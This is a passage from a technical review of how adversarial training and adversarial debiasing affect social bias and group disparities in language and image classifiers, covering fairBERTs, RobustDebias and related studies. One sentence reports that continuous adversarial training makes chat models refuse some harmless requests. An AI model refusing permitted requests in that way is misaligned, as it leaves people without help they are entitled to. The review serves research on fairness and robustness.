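2. They added random noise to the embeddings of the word for the group, such as "Italy", which disrupts the cue that triggers the stereotype.
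3. They restored one activation from the first run and measured how much of the preference came back.

The result is a ratio:

(restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the preference is 0.20 on the clean text, 0.05 with noise and 0.17 after the restoration, the ratio is 0.12 / 0.15, or 0.8, so restoring that one activation recovers most of the preference lost to noise. The same locations mattered before and after instruction training. Activations copied from the earlier version of a model into the later one restored the preference about as well as the later model's own activations. The strength of the preference changed only modestly. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

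Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to take place during pre-training. Their results support only the narrower claim that ordinary later training leaves bias largely intact. None of the later stages they studied used adversarial training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and both benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, not what it writes when given a task. AdvSumm could make BART less likely to write "Vietnamese" in a summary without removing the model's association between name and nationality. Running a StereoSet-style test on BART before and after AdvSumm would show whether this happens.

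Other evidence suggests that later training can do more if it targets bias directly. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) also describes bias as becoming entrenched during pre-training, but reports reducing it afterwards by training models to forget stereotypes and retain anti-stereotypes. Unlike AdvSumm, this approach needs examples of the stereotypes it is meant to remove.

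Timing also matters for the missing test of ALUM. Yahia and colleagues recommend early intervention, but Liu and colleagues switched on ALUM's penalty only halfway through BERT's pre-training, and for RoBERTa only after ordinary pre-training had finished. If BERT acquires stereotypes as early as OLMo 2 does, the penalty came too late in both cases to stop them forming. A test of whether adversarial pre-training prevents bias would need to apply the penalty from the first steps, when the extra computation is hardest to justify.

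Early intervention might not be enough either. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues reduced the bias of pre-trained models before fine-tuning them on two classification tasks, but this did little to make the classifiers less discriminatory. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the remaining disparities better, although pre-training still played a part. The same could be true of summaries. BART may have learnt to link names with nationalities from pre-training, the XSum articles, or both, and Gupta and colleagues' experiments don't separate these sources. Fine-tuning BART on XSum articles with the names exchanged at random would be one way to test whether the articles contribute.

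## When adversarial training widens gaps between groups

In most of the studies of classifiers and summaries, robust training narrowed the gaps between groups or left them about the same, although strong logit pairing widened one gap. Research on images gives more cause for concern, because adversarial training reduces accuracy far more on some kinds of photograph than on others. Those experiments compared things like cats and cars, although some authors cite them as evidence that adversarial training harms groups of people.

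### Cats and cars

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained two image networks of the same design on CIFAR10, one in the ordinary way and the other on images altered by projected gradient descent, which could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. CIFAR10's ten classes have equal numbers of photographs, so rarity can't explain differences between them. The table shows error rates in per cent.

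| Class | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Plane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 44.9 |
| Truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 42.3 |
| Frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 51.5 |
| Horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 47.0 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 74.7 |
| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 68.4 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |

Adversarial training raised error on unaltered photographs by 23.5 percentage points for cats but only 2.9 for ships. The ordinary network misclassified every attacked photograph, and adversarial training cut that error rate by 65.7 points for cars but only 17.3 for cats, the smallest reduction for any class. Xu and colleagues found similar disparities with a larger network, with photographs of house numbers, and with randomised smoothing, the approach behind SAFER.

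Xu and colleagues describe the differences between classes as negligible under ordinary training, but the ordinary network already made about six times as many errors on cats as on cars. Adversarial training tripled the gap in error rates, from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, but left the ratio about the same. Perhaps adversarial training makes the network worse overall, and error rates rise by the most percentage points on the hardest classes. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

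### Two classes of unequal spread

To separate the two effects, they built a simple problem in which average accuracy barely changes. Each input is a single number in the version below. One class is compact and the other is K times as spread out:

compact class: x ~ N(−η, σ²)

scattered class: x ~ N(η, K²σ²)

N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and the two classes are equally common. The classifier assigns every x above a threshold t to the scattered class. An attacker can move each point by up to ε towards the other class, so the best robust classifier sets its threshold as if both centres were ε closer to zero. The best threshold is

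t = K · √( 4m²/(K² − 1)² + 2σ² log K/(K² − 1) ) − m(K² + 1)/(K² − 1)

where m is η for ordinary training and η − ε for robust training. With η = 2, σ = 1, K = 2 and ε = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.34 | −0.08 |
| Error, compact class | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Error, scattered class | 12.1% | 14.9% |
| Average error | 8.5% | 8.8% |
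| Error under attack, compact class | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| Error under attack, scattered class | 17.9% | 21.5% |
| Average error under attack | 15.1% | 14.6% |

Average error on unaltered inputs rises by 0.3 points, but the gap between the classes grows from 7.3 to 12.1 points, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the wider gap. The attack pushes the compact class's dense cluster towards the threshold. Moving the threshold away from that cluster prevents more errors than it causes among the thinly spread examples on the other side. Robust training therefore lowers average error under attack but raises the scattered class's error, with or without an attack.

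In this example, adversarial training lowers the compact class's error on unaltered inputs, whereas in CIFAR10 it raised the error of every class. Xu and colleagues reproduce the CIFAR10 pattern by adding many weak signals that an attacker can reverse. A robust classifier has to ignore these signals, which raises error for both classes, but more for the scattered one.

Unequal class frequency can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analyses linear classifiers for two normally distributed classes with equal spread, one rarer than the other. It proves that the best robust classifier always has a larger accuracy gap between the classes than the best ordinary one. In one example, where one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other, robust training raises the rarer class's error from under 0.1% to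 50%.

However, this result depends on how the data are distributed. Hu and colleagues proved that robust training leaves the gap unchanged or narrows it for some distributions in which extreme values are common. In their experiments, the gap added by robust training grew with class imbalance on handwritten digits but nearly vanished on heavily imbalanced CIFAR10 data, where the ordinary network already misclassified almost all of the rarer class.

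### Larger perturbations and fairly adversarial training

Ma, Wang and Liu tested whether stronger adversarial training makes the disparity worse in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022). They trained networks on CIFAR10 with perturbations of up to 4, 8, 12 or 16 colour levels, then attacked them all with the fast gradient sign method, using perturbations of up to 16 levels. For one network, going from the smallest training perturbation to the largest raised average accuracy under attack from 28.9% to 41.3%. Accuracy on ships rose from 34.2% to 62.4%, but accuracy on cats fell from 12.0% to 7.8% and on deer from 17.5% to 13.7%. The standard deviation of accuracy across the ten classes rose from about 11 points to 20.

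Ma and colleagues support this with a theory of two normally distributed classes, in which the variance between classes grows with the training perturbation. Hu and colleagues report critical flaws in the proof of another theorem, which compares adversarial with ordinary training. The experiments don't depend on that theorem, and Hu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for normally distributed data.

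Their remedy, fairly adversarial training (FAT), adds a penalty on the differences between classes:

min over θ of [ R + λ · (1/C) Σ (R_c − R̄)² ]

R is the average loss on perturbed inputs, R_c is the same loss for class c, R̄ is the mean of the R_c, and C is the number of classes. Suppose one model has losses of 1.0 and 2.0 on two equally common classes, and another has losses of 1.5 and 1.7. With λ = 1, the objective is 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 for the first model and 1.6 + 0.01 = 1.61 for the second. The second model is therefore better under FAT's objective, despite its higher average loss.

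The improvement was small. With the largest training perturbation, FAT reduced the variance across classes under the fast gradient sign attack from 0.0352 to 0.0332, which lowered the standard deviation from 18.8 to 18.2 points. Average accuracy under attack hardly changed. Under a 20-step attack, the variance fell by 17%. Ma and colleagues report no variation between training runs, so it is hard to say how reliable the smaller differences are.

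An earlier method from Xu and colleagues did more for the worst class. It raises the training weight of any class whose error is too far above average, and can also enlarge that class's perturbations. With weighting alone, the worst class's error on unaltered CIFAR10 photographs fell from 33.8% to 22.5%, while average error rose only from 15.5% to 16.0%. Both methods require the class of each training example. Developers always have this information when the classes are labels, but seldom when they are based on the writer's dialect or ethnicity.

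### Unequal robustness in photographs of people

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, did compare groups of people. They measured robustness bias, which is the difference in how easily an attacker can change correct predictions for one group and for everyone else:

RB = | P(d > τ for the group) − P(d > τ for everyone else) |

Here d is the distance from an input to the nearest point at which the prediction changes, and τ is how far the attacker can move the input. In the paper's illustration, a classifier labels every point correctly, but the attacker can reach 70% of one group and only 30% of the other, a bias of 0.4. A different boundary through the same data is equally accurate but leaves 30% of each group within reach, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the two classifiers.

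Nanda and colleagues estimated these distances for networks that predict a person's age group from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. In all the fully trained networks, faces labelled as black tended to be less robust than others, and faces labelled as Asian tended to be more robust. In a simpler model, where the distances could be calculated exactly, black faces were again closer to the boundary, but women's faces were not. Networks pre-trained on other photographs already had some of these biases after one pass through the face data.

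None of these networks had adversarial training, so the study shows that some groups can start out easier to attack but doesn't test whether adversarial training widens the difference. Adversarial training plausibly could, because the most vulnerable classes in Xu and colleagues' results gained the least protection from it. Testing this would require training the face networks adversarially.

### Why a gap between labels is not a gap between people

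Suppose a toxicity classifier scores 1,000 comments in each of two dialects. In dialect A, 100 comments are toxic, and in dialect B, 300 are. Adversarial training makes the classifier less likely to flag any comment, by the same amount in both dialects.

| | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | All errors, dialect A | All errors, dialect B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 5% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
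| After | 30% | 3% | 5.7% | 11.1% |

The gap between the two labels grows from 5 points to 27. The equalised odds gap between the dialects stays at zero, because the classifier has the same error rate for both dialects within each label. But the gap in overall error grows from 1.0 to 5.4 points, because a larger share of dialect B's comments have the label with the higher error rate. A widening gap between labels can therefore affect people unequally, depending on how the labels are distributed and how fairness is measured.

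Error rates can also be equal across labels but unequal across dialects. A classifier could misclassify 10% of both toxic and harmless comments in one dialect and 20% of both in the other. If each label had the same mix of dialects, the two labels would have equal error rates, and the method of Ma and colleagues would find almost nothing to correct.

Much of the research still concerns gaps between class labels. *GF-Score* (2026), which offers a way to audit trained models for unequal robustness, reviews the literature from the first reports of gaps of over 30 points to work from 2025 and 2026, and describes the problem throughout as disparity between classes.

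### What the evidence covers in language

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) state in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey that covers language models, that adversarial training can unintentionally make fairness worse. They cite a study by Xu and colleagues, which tested only image classifiers and compared results only between labels. They also suggest, without citing support for this mechanism, that robust models may rely on features that penalise some demographic groups more than others. Their example is a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that hate speech detectors too often flagged inoffensive African American English. Those detectors had learnt their bias from ordinary training data, and neither study tested an adversarially trained language model.

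The concern that adversarial training could widen gaps between groups is still reasonable. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that language models predict the words of young white men best and those of young non-white men worst, and that they do poorly on African American English. If a classifier finds a dialect harder, or sees little of it in training, the theories of Xu, Hu and their colleagues suggest how robust training could make that disadvantage worse. Those theories are about labels, though, and nobody has shown that dialects behave the same way in a model's embedding space.

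Direct tests are hard to find, partly because "adversarial training" can also mean adversarial debiasing, which need not alter the inputs. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) uses the term in this sense when it describes adversarial training as a common way to reduce bias in language processing.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) ran the closest test in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxicity on Jigsaw and on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. They then tried adversarial training with one-step embedding perturbations. The table shows accuracy before and after.

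| Classifier and data | Unaltered text | Attacked text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 42.7 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 → 94.9 | 0.0 → 69.0 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 → 83.2 | 0.2 → 35.0 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 → 86.9 | 0.0 → 38.7 |

Average accuracy on unaltered text rose slightly in all four cases, unlike on CIFAR10, but a small group could still have lost accuracy. These are also the best results from ten passes through the training data. On Jigsaw, BERT's accuracy on attacked text fell from 42.7% to 10.9% after one more pass.

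Furniturewala and Zubiaga had identity labels for both datasets but did not break down the results of adversarial training by group. They did so only for another defence, which switches off two of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. With BERT on Jigsaw, this defence restored 57.5 points of accuracy on attacked comments about white people and 49.7 on those about black people. These figures measure how well the defence worked for each group, not how easily an attacker could fool the classifier, because they come from texts that had already fooled it. Furniturewala and Zubiaga nevertheless describe the differences as unequal vulnerability.

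By contrast, adversarial training improved fairness in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), which searched for cases where changing an identity term changed a small text classifier's decision and retrained the classifier on them. The improvement averaged 60.2%. For one classifier of Wikipedia comments, it was 72.4% for terms about countries, 64.2% for race and 54.2% for religion. The paper measured fairness by whether decisions stay the same when identity terms change. As the surgeon example showed, a classifier can pass that test and still make more errors on one group's texts.

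Outside language, Pruksachatkun and colleagues cite a conflict between equalised odds and adversarial robustness in records of criminal defendants and in census data.

The risk may be greatest for chat models. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the disparity grew with the size of the perturbation. Methods such as SMART use tiny perturbations that usually improve accuracy, but continuous adversarial training uses much larger ones. It already makes chat models refuse some harmless requests, and the papers report only overall refusal rates. Researchers could write the same harmless requests in several dialects, or with different identity terms, and compare refusal rates before and after training. For classifiers, they could use the identity labels in Jigsaw to compare true positive and false positive rates across groups as ε increases.

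## Hiding protected attributes with a generator and a discriminator: fairBERTs and related systems

Most of the methods covered so far aim at robustness or accuracy, and if they reduce social bias, they do so as a side effect. Adversarial debiasing targets bias directly. It trains the main model so that a second network, called the adversary or discriminator, cannot recover a protected attribute such as gender. Unlike AdvSumm, it requires developers to choose the attribute and label it in the training data.

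### The original method

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, describe a general version in which the adversary receives the main model's output. From the output alone, it can predict a person's sex whenever the model gives men and women positive predictions at different rates. Training the main model to prevent this leads to equal rates, a criterion called demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the correct label, the output adds to what the label reveals about sex only when the model's error rates differ between men and women. Training then leads to equal error rates, a criterion called equalised odds.

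The adversary's weights move to lower its own loss. The main model's weights move in the direction opposite to

g_P − proj(g_P) − α · g_A

Here g_P is the gradient of the main model's loss and g_A is the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the main model's weights. The projection proj(g_P) is the part of g_P that lies along g_A. Subtracting it removes any part of the ordinary update that would lower the adversary's loss, and the last term, with weight α, raises that loss.

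Suppose g_P is (3, 1), g_A is (2, 0) and α is 1. Without the projection, the expression gives (1, 1), so the update lowers the first weight and the adversary's loss falls. The projection is (3, 0), so the full expression gives (−2, 1), and the update raises both the first weight and the adversary's loss.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the model meets the chosen criterion if training converges and the adversary is strong enough. The proof assumes simpler loss functions than neural networks usually have. They also warn that the wrong settings quickly make training diverge. They tested the method on census records, using a simple model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000.

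| Error rate | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners wrongly predicted to earn more | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Both gaps nearly vanished, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the gap in missed high earners shrank almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men, and it was hardly any better at recognising high-earning women.

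The method also changed how a model completed word analogies. For "he is to she as doctor is to", the top three answers were "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée" before debiasing, and "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician" afterwards.

Later work on text usually lets the adversary read a hidden layer instead of the output:

min over θ of max over φ of [ L_task − λ · L_adv ]

The maximum over the adversary's parameters, φ, makes its loss, L_adv, as small as possible. The minimum over the main model's parameters, θ, raises L_adv while keeping the task loss low. A common shortcut is gradient reversal, in which a layer between the two networks passes the hidden vector forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. A single backward pass then trains the adversary to predict the attribute and the main model to remove it. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human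 Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) still uses gradient reversal, with RoBERTa.

### How fairBERTs works

*fairBERTs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a generator to the discriminator. The generator produces a perturbation that masks gender in BERT's internal representation. This perturbation is meant to help the model, and it remains part of the classifier after training. GenerAT's generator instead alters words to make a classifier more robust.

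BERT produces a vector for each token and a summary vector h, which normally goes straight to the classifier. Before training, the program adds a copy of the training texts with gendered words swapped. It reverses the gender labels of the copies and keeps their task labels. For each batch, it then does the following:

1. It runs BERT to obtain the summary vector h and the token vectors s.
2. The generator G reads s and produces a perturbation δ = G(s), which has the same size as h.
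3. The program adds the two to get h + δ.
4. The discriminator D predicts the gender label z from h + δ and from h, and the program updates D to lower L_D.
5. The classifier f predicts the task label y from h + δ and from h, and the program updates G to lower L_G.

The two losses are

L_D = J(D(h + δ), z) + a · J(D(h), z)

L_G = −J(D(h + δ), z) + b · [ J(f(h + δ), y) + c · J(f(h), y) ]

J is the cross-entropy loss, and a, b and c are weights. The second term of L_D trains the discriminator on the unperturbed vector, where gender is easier to detect. In L_G, the first term rewards the generator for the discriminator's mistakes, and the terms in brackets preserve task accuracy. The last term doesn't depend on the generator, so it has an effect only if the classifier or BERT is also being trained. The published algorithm has no step for updating either, but presumably they are updated together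 with the generator.

The generator's loss favours a discriminator that is wrong over one that is unsure. The discriminator's cross-entropy is 0.69 when it gives the correct gender a probability of 50% and 2.30 when it gives it only 10%, and the generator's loss treats the higher value as better. This is a weakness because a discriminator that is reliably wrong reveals gender as clearly as one that is reliably right, since anyone can reverse its answers. The discriminator can also learn to reverse them, and the generator then has to change again.

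### Toxicity, sentiment and borrowed perturbations

Li and colleagues tested fairBERTs on detecting toxic comments from Jigsaw and classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews. Gender was closely linked to the label in the training data, but the test data was balanced. In the Jigsaw training set, about 87% of the toxic comments mentioned women, while 84% of the harmless ones mentioned men.

The table shows the toxicity results. The parity gap is the difference between the genders in how often the classifier flags a comment, and the opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rates. Both are in percentage points. The last column shows how often the prediction stayed the same after gendered words were swapped. A fourth measure, the ratio of the two genders' flagging rates, also improved.

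| Model and training | Accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap | Unchanged by swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.3% | 6.7 | 8.2 | 84.8% |
| BERT, logit pairing | 89.1% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 98.9% |
| BERT, fairBERTs without swapped texts | 92.9% | 2.3 | 2.2 | 89.8% |
| BERT, fairBERTs | 90.7% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 99.8% |
| BERT with borrowed perturbation | 90.7% | 3.2 | 3.5 | 89.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.0% | 11.4 | 10.8 | 81.1% |
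| RoBERTa, logit pairing | 90.2% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 98.9% |
| RoBERTa, fairBERTs without swapped texts | 92.7% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa, fairBERTs | 90.9% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa with borrowed perturbation | 90.5% | 5.2 | 4.3 | 85.6% |

The version without swapped texts gives the best evidence of the generator and discriminator's own effect. With BERT, it cut the opportunity gap by nearly three quarters and lost only 0.4 points of accuracy. When swapped texts were added, gendered words had almost no effect on the classifier's predictions, but accuracy fell by a further 2.2 points. The comparison doesn't include ordinary BERT trained on the same swapped texts, so some of the full system's advantage may come from data augmentation alone.

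The lead of fairBERTs over logit pairing is small, although Li and colleagues conclude that fairBERTs beats the other methods by a significant margin. The test set has 500 toxic comments for each gender, so opportunity gaps of 1.8 and 0.8 points amount to nine and four comments. The accuracy advantage over logit pairing, 1.6 points with BERT and 0.7 with RoBERTa, is also small compared with the variation between training runs.

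There was little bias to remove on Yelp. With BERT, the opportunity gap fell from 2.7 points to 1.1 (from ten reviews to four), and accuracy rose slightly to 99.5%. Another RoBERTa model supplied the sentiment labels, so accuracy partly measures agreement between similar models.

Hiding gendered words such as "she" and "woman" may not be enough. For one Yelp review, ordinary BERT relied heavily on the name "Sally", which a list of such words would have missed, while fairBERTs relied on "great" and "lush".

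Li and colleagues also tested whether the generator works with classifiers it did not train with (the rows marked "borrowed perturbation"). They added its perturbations to the summary vectors of ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. This more than halved the opportunity gap in both models, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points for BERT and 1.5 for RoBERTa. BERT lost as much accuracy as it did with the full system, and its fairness improved less. The test covered only toxicity, so it doesn't show whether a generator trained on one task can help with another.

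### Dialogue, continued pre-training and gender words

Some differences between a chatbot's replies about men and women are reasonable, so Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, tried to remove only the biased ones. They first trained a network to split a sentence into two vectors, one for acceptable gender features, such as the word "actress", and one for everything else. Its training sentences excluded offensive language, strong sentiment, and words about careers or family. They then trained the dialogue model so that one discriminator could recognise gender from the first vector, while another could not recognise it from the second.

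Before this training, the model's replies to Twitter messages were offensive 17.5% of the time when the message was about a man and 22.3% when it was about a woman. Afterwards the rates were 12.8% and 13.3%. Word overlap with real replies hardly changed, and the replies became more varied. The gender gap in career words also narrowed, but because the model almost stopped using them. They fell from 0.0136 to 0.0006 per reply for men and from 0.0019 to 0.0004 for women. The "acceptable" features can also include stereotypes about appearance. For example, the trained model answered a message about a sick boy by calling him handsome, and the same message about a girl by calling her beautiful.

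In *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning*, Ernst, Marton and colleagues (2023) applied gradient reversal during continued pre-training of BERT-base, a small model by current standards. They trained the model to predict masked words in biographies while training a discriminator to identify the subject's gender. They then compared how this model and a control trained without the discriminator completed sentences about men and women.

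The version with the stronger adversarial penalty had smaller gender differences than the control on all four measures of sentiment and attitude, though two differences remained statistically significant. It was also trained on 50% more data than the control. The version with the weaker penalty was trained on the same amount of data as the control and had smaller gender differences on only two measures. Both versions predicted words almost as well as the control.

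Gender-tuning has no discriminator. Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-tuning*, masked gendered words during fine-tuning, let the language model fill the gaps, and trained the classifier to give the altered text its original label:

L = α · L_fill + (1 − α) · L_task

L_fill is the loss on the masked words. The method does not search for the most harmful replacement, so it is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training. In a sample of 300 altered texts, 46% had a neutral word such as "person" in place of the gendered one, 29% were unchanged, and only 17% had a word of the opposite gender.

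They measured bias with SEAT, which tests whether a model represents sentences about men as closer to some topics, such as careers, and sentences about women as closer to others, such as family. A score of zero means no association. BERT's average score fell from 0.29 to 0.18 after fine-tuning on film-review sentiment, from 0.18 to 0.10 on grammar, and from 0.37 to 0.09 on matching questions to answers. Accuracy rose by about 0.1 points or less. On sentiment, however, the whole improvement came from one test, which measures how names are associated with mathematics and art. The average of the other five tests rose from 0.11 to 0.15.

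### RobustDebias

RobustDebias also has no discriminator. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, replaced the usual average loss with distributionally robust optimisation, the worst-group objective mentioned in the section on AdvSumm:

min over θ of max over g of E_g [ L(θ) ]

E_g is the average over group g. WARDEN's reweighting of harmful requests belongs to the same family of methods. Here the loss is computed on masked words in template sentences that mention people of different genders, races and religions. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs BERT's representations, sorts the sentences into six groups, with extra weight on categories of bias that are rare in the data.

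Within each group, the program averages only the six largest losses, then trains on the group with the highest average. For example, suppose it used the two largest losses instead of six, and one group had losses of 1, 1, 4 and 5 while another had four losses of 3. Averaged over all four losses, the groups score 2.75 and 3, so the second has the higher average loss. Averaged over the two largest, they score 4.5 and 3, so the program trains on the first. One passage in the paper describes averaging over all groups instead of choosing the worst.

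The next table compares this objective with ordinary training on the same 157,076 sentences. Stereotype and CrowS-Pairs scores are best near 50, and higher is better for the other scores.

| Measure | BERT, ordinary | BERT, RobustDebias | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, language modelling | 83.8 | 85.4 | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| StereoSet, stereotype | 59.2 | 52.3 | 65.1 | 54.9 |
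| StereoSet, combined | 68.4 | 81.5 | 62.2 | 81.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 57.7 | 52.3 | 60.3 | 53.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 62.4 | 56.7 | 65.8 | 54.3 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 65.0 | 50.9 | 60.0 | 52.1 |

The language modelling scores rose slightly, so damage to language ability does not explain the lower stereotype scores. AutoDebias, an older method in the same paper, does show such damage, with a stereotype score of 53.2 but a language modelling score of only 63.7.

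On CrowS-Pairs, RobustDebias was best or second best of five debiasing methods for gender, but its race score of 56.7 was further from 50 than those of the other four. Gandhi and colleagues write that it was best or second best for both. It is also unclear how much chance could have affected the results, because the paper describes a single training run in one place and an average of five in another.

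### Recovering the attribute after training

An attribute can remain in a model's representations even when the discriminator can no longer detect it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a recurrent network to classify the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to identify the writer's race, which they inferred from dialect. The adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, no better than guessing. They then froze the network and trained a new attacker on its representations, which reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in training. When the network was trained without an adversary, an attacker reached 64.5%.

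The new attacker was no stronger than the defeated adversary, since both had the same architecture. It probably did better because it trained on a fixed representation, while the original adversary trained on one that kept changing. Using five adversaries reduced recovery to 54.8%, but with ten the network failed to learn the task.

This objection applies to fairBERTs. Li and colleagues present two-dimensional plots in which the genders are separate before the perturbation and mixed after it. But points that overlap in two dimensions may still be separable in the hundreds of dimensions BERT uses, and Li and colleagues do not report testing a newly trained attacker. The plots also show that the unperturbed summary vector still reveals gender. Liu and colleagues did train new classifiers for the dialogue system, and these recovered gender from the supposedly gender-free vector 68% of the time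 on Twitter and 60% on Reddit. Liu and colleagues call this just slightly better than guessing, which understates the Twitter result.

One reply is that errors can become more equal even if the attribute remains recoverable. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, used several discriminators and a penalty that encourages each to detect different traces of race. Dialect was linked to sentiment in their training tweets but not in their test tweets. Linear removal, the other method in the table, repeatedly finds the directions that reveal race and deletes them.

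| Training | Accuracy | True positive gap | Race recovered from hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% |
| Linear removal | 68.5% | 25.1 | 66.6% |
| One discriminator | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% |
| Several diverse discriminators | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% |

Adversarial training barely reduced how well race could be recovered from the hidden layer, yet it cut the gap by more than half. Linear removal hid race better but left a much larger gap. The final layer can evidently learn to make less use of information that is still there. Race was also harder to recover from the output, with accuracy in predicting it falling from 70.1% to 61.1% when diverse discriminators were used. The objection is therefore less serious for someone who wants fairer decisions, but it remains serious for anyone who wants to keep the attribute private or plans to train a new classifier on the same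 representations.

### Naming the attribute in advance

A discriminator for gender gives no protection against bias about religion or disability. More discriminators could be added, as Ernst and colleagues suggest for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, but they did not test this. Labels for protected attributes are also hard to obtain. Elazar and Goldberg's race labels were predicted from writers' words and locations, so the adversary learnt to recognise a dialect rather than race itself.

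Methods without a discriminator still have this requirement. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that Gender-tuning misses any bias not covered by its word list. Newer methods for large language models adjust or switch off components inside the model. *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (2025) identifies these components using a prepared set of fairness questions, and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses sentences that name demographic groups.

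RobustDebias comes closest to an answer, because it needs no word list and treats several kinds of bias in one model. But it still requires a label for the category of bias in each sentence. A similar method without those labels did nearly as well on StereoSet, where BERT's stereotype score was 53.3, compared with 52.3 for RobustDebias. However, all the training sentences were about gender, race or religion, so the choice of data had already specified the attributes. When sentences about age, body type and ability outnumbered those about gender, race and religion, RobustDebias's stereotype score for BERT rose to 56.5.

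### From bias benchmarks to real tasks

A model that scores better on StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs may not make fairer decisions. Ernst and colleagues avoided measures based on a model's internal associations because earlier studies had found that such measures do not reliably predict fairness on a task. The results of Steed and colleagues, described in the section on AdvSumm, also suggest this.

This objection applies most strongly to RobustDebias, which has no published results for error rates by group on a task. Gender-tuning's accuracy figures come from real tasks, but its bias figures come only from SEAT. The results for fairBERTs and for Han and colleagues' diverse discriminators are more convincing because they measure errors on the task itself.

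Ernst and colleagues offer some evidence that the effect of debiasing a model can last through fine-tuning. Their debiased models had smaller gender gaps than the control in classifying occupations from biographies. To preserve the effect, however, they had to freeze more of the network during fine-tuning, which lowered accuracy. Rebalancing the training data, which needs no adversary, gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

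People mostly adapt chat models by prompting, which does not change the parameters and so cannot overwrite earlier debiasing. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that a model's existing biases tend to persist when people prompt it for a task, and that no debiasing prompt prevented this consistently across models. In several tests, the correlation between the original and the prompted bias stayed near 0.9. This makes it more plausible that reducing bias in the underlying model would also help in prompted use, but none of the adversarial systems in this section has been tested this way.
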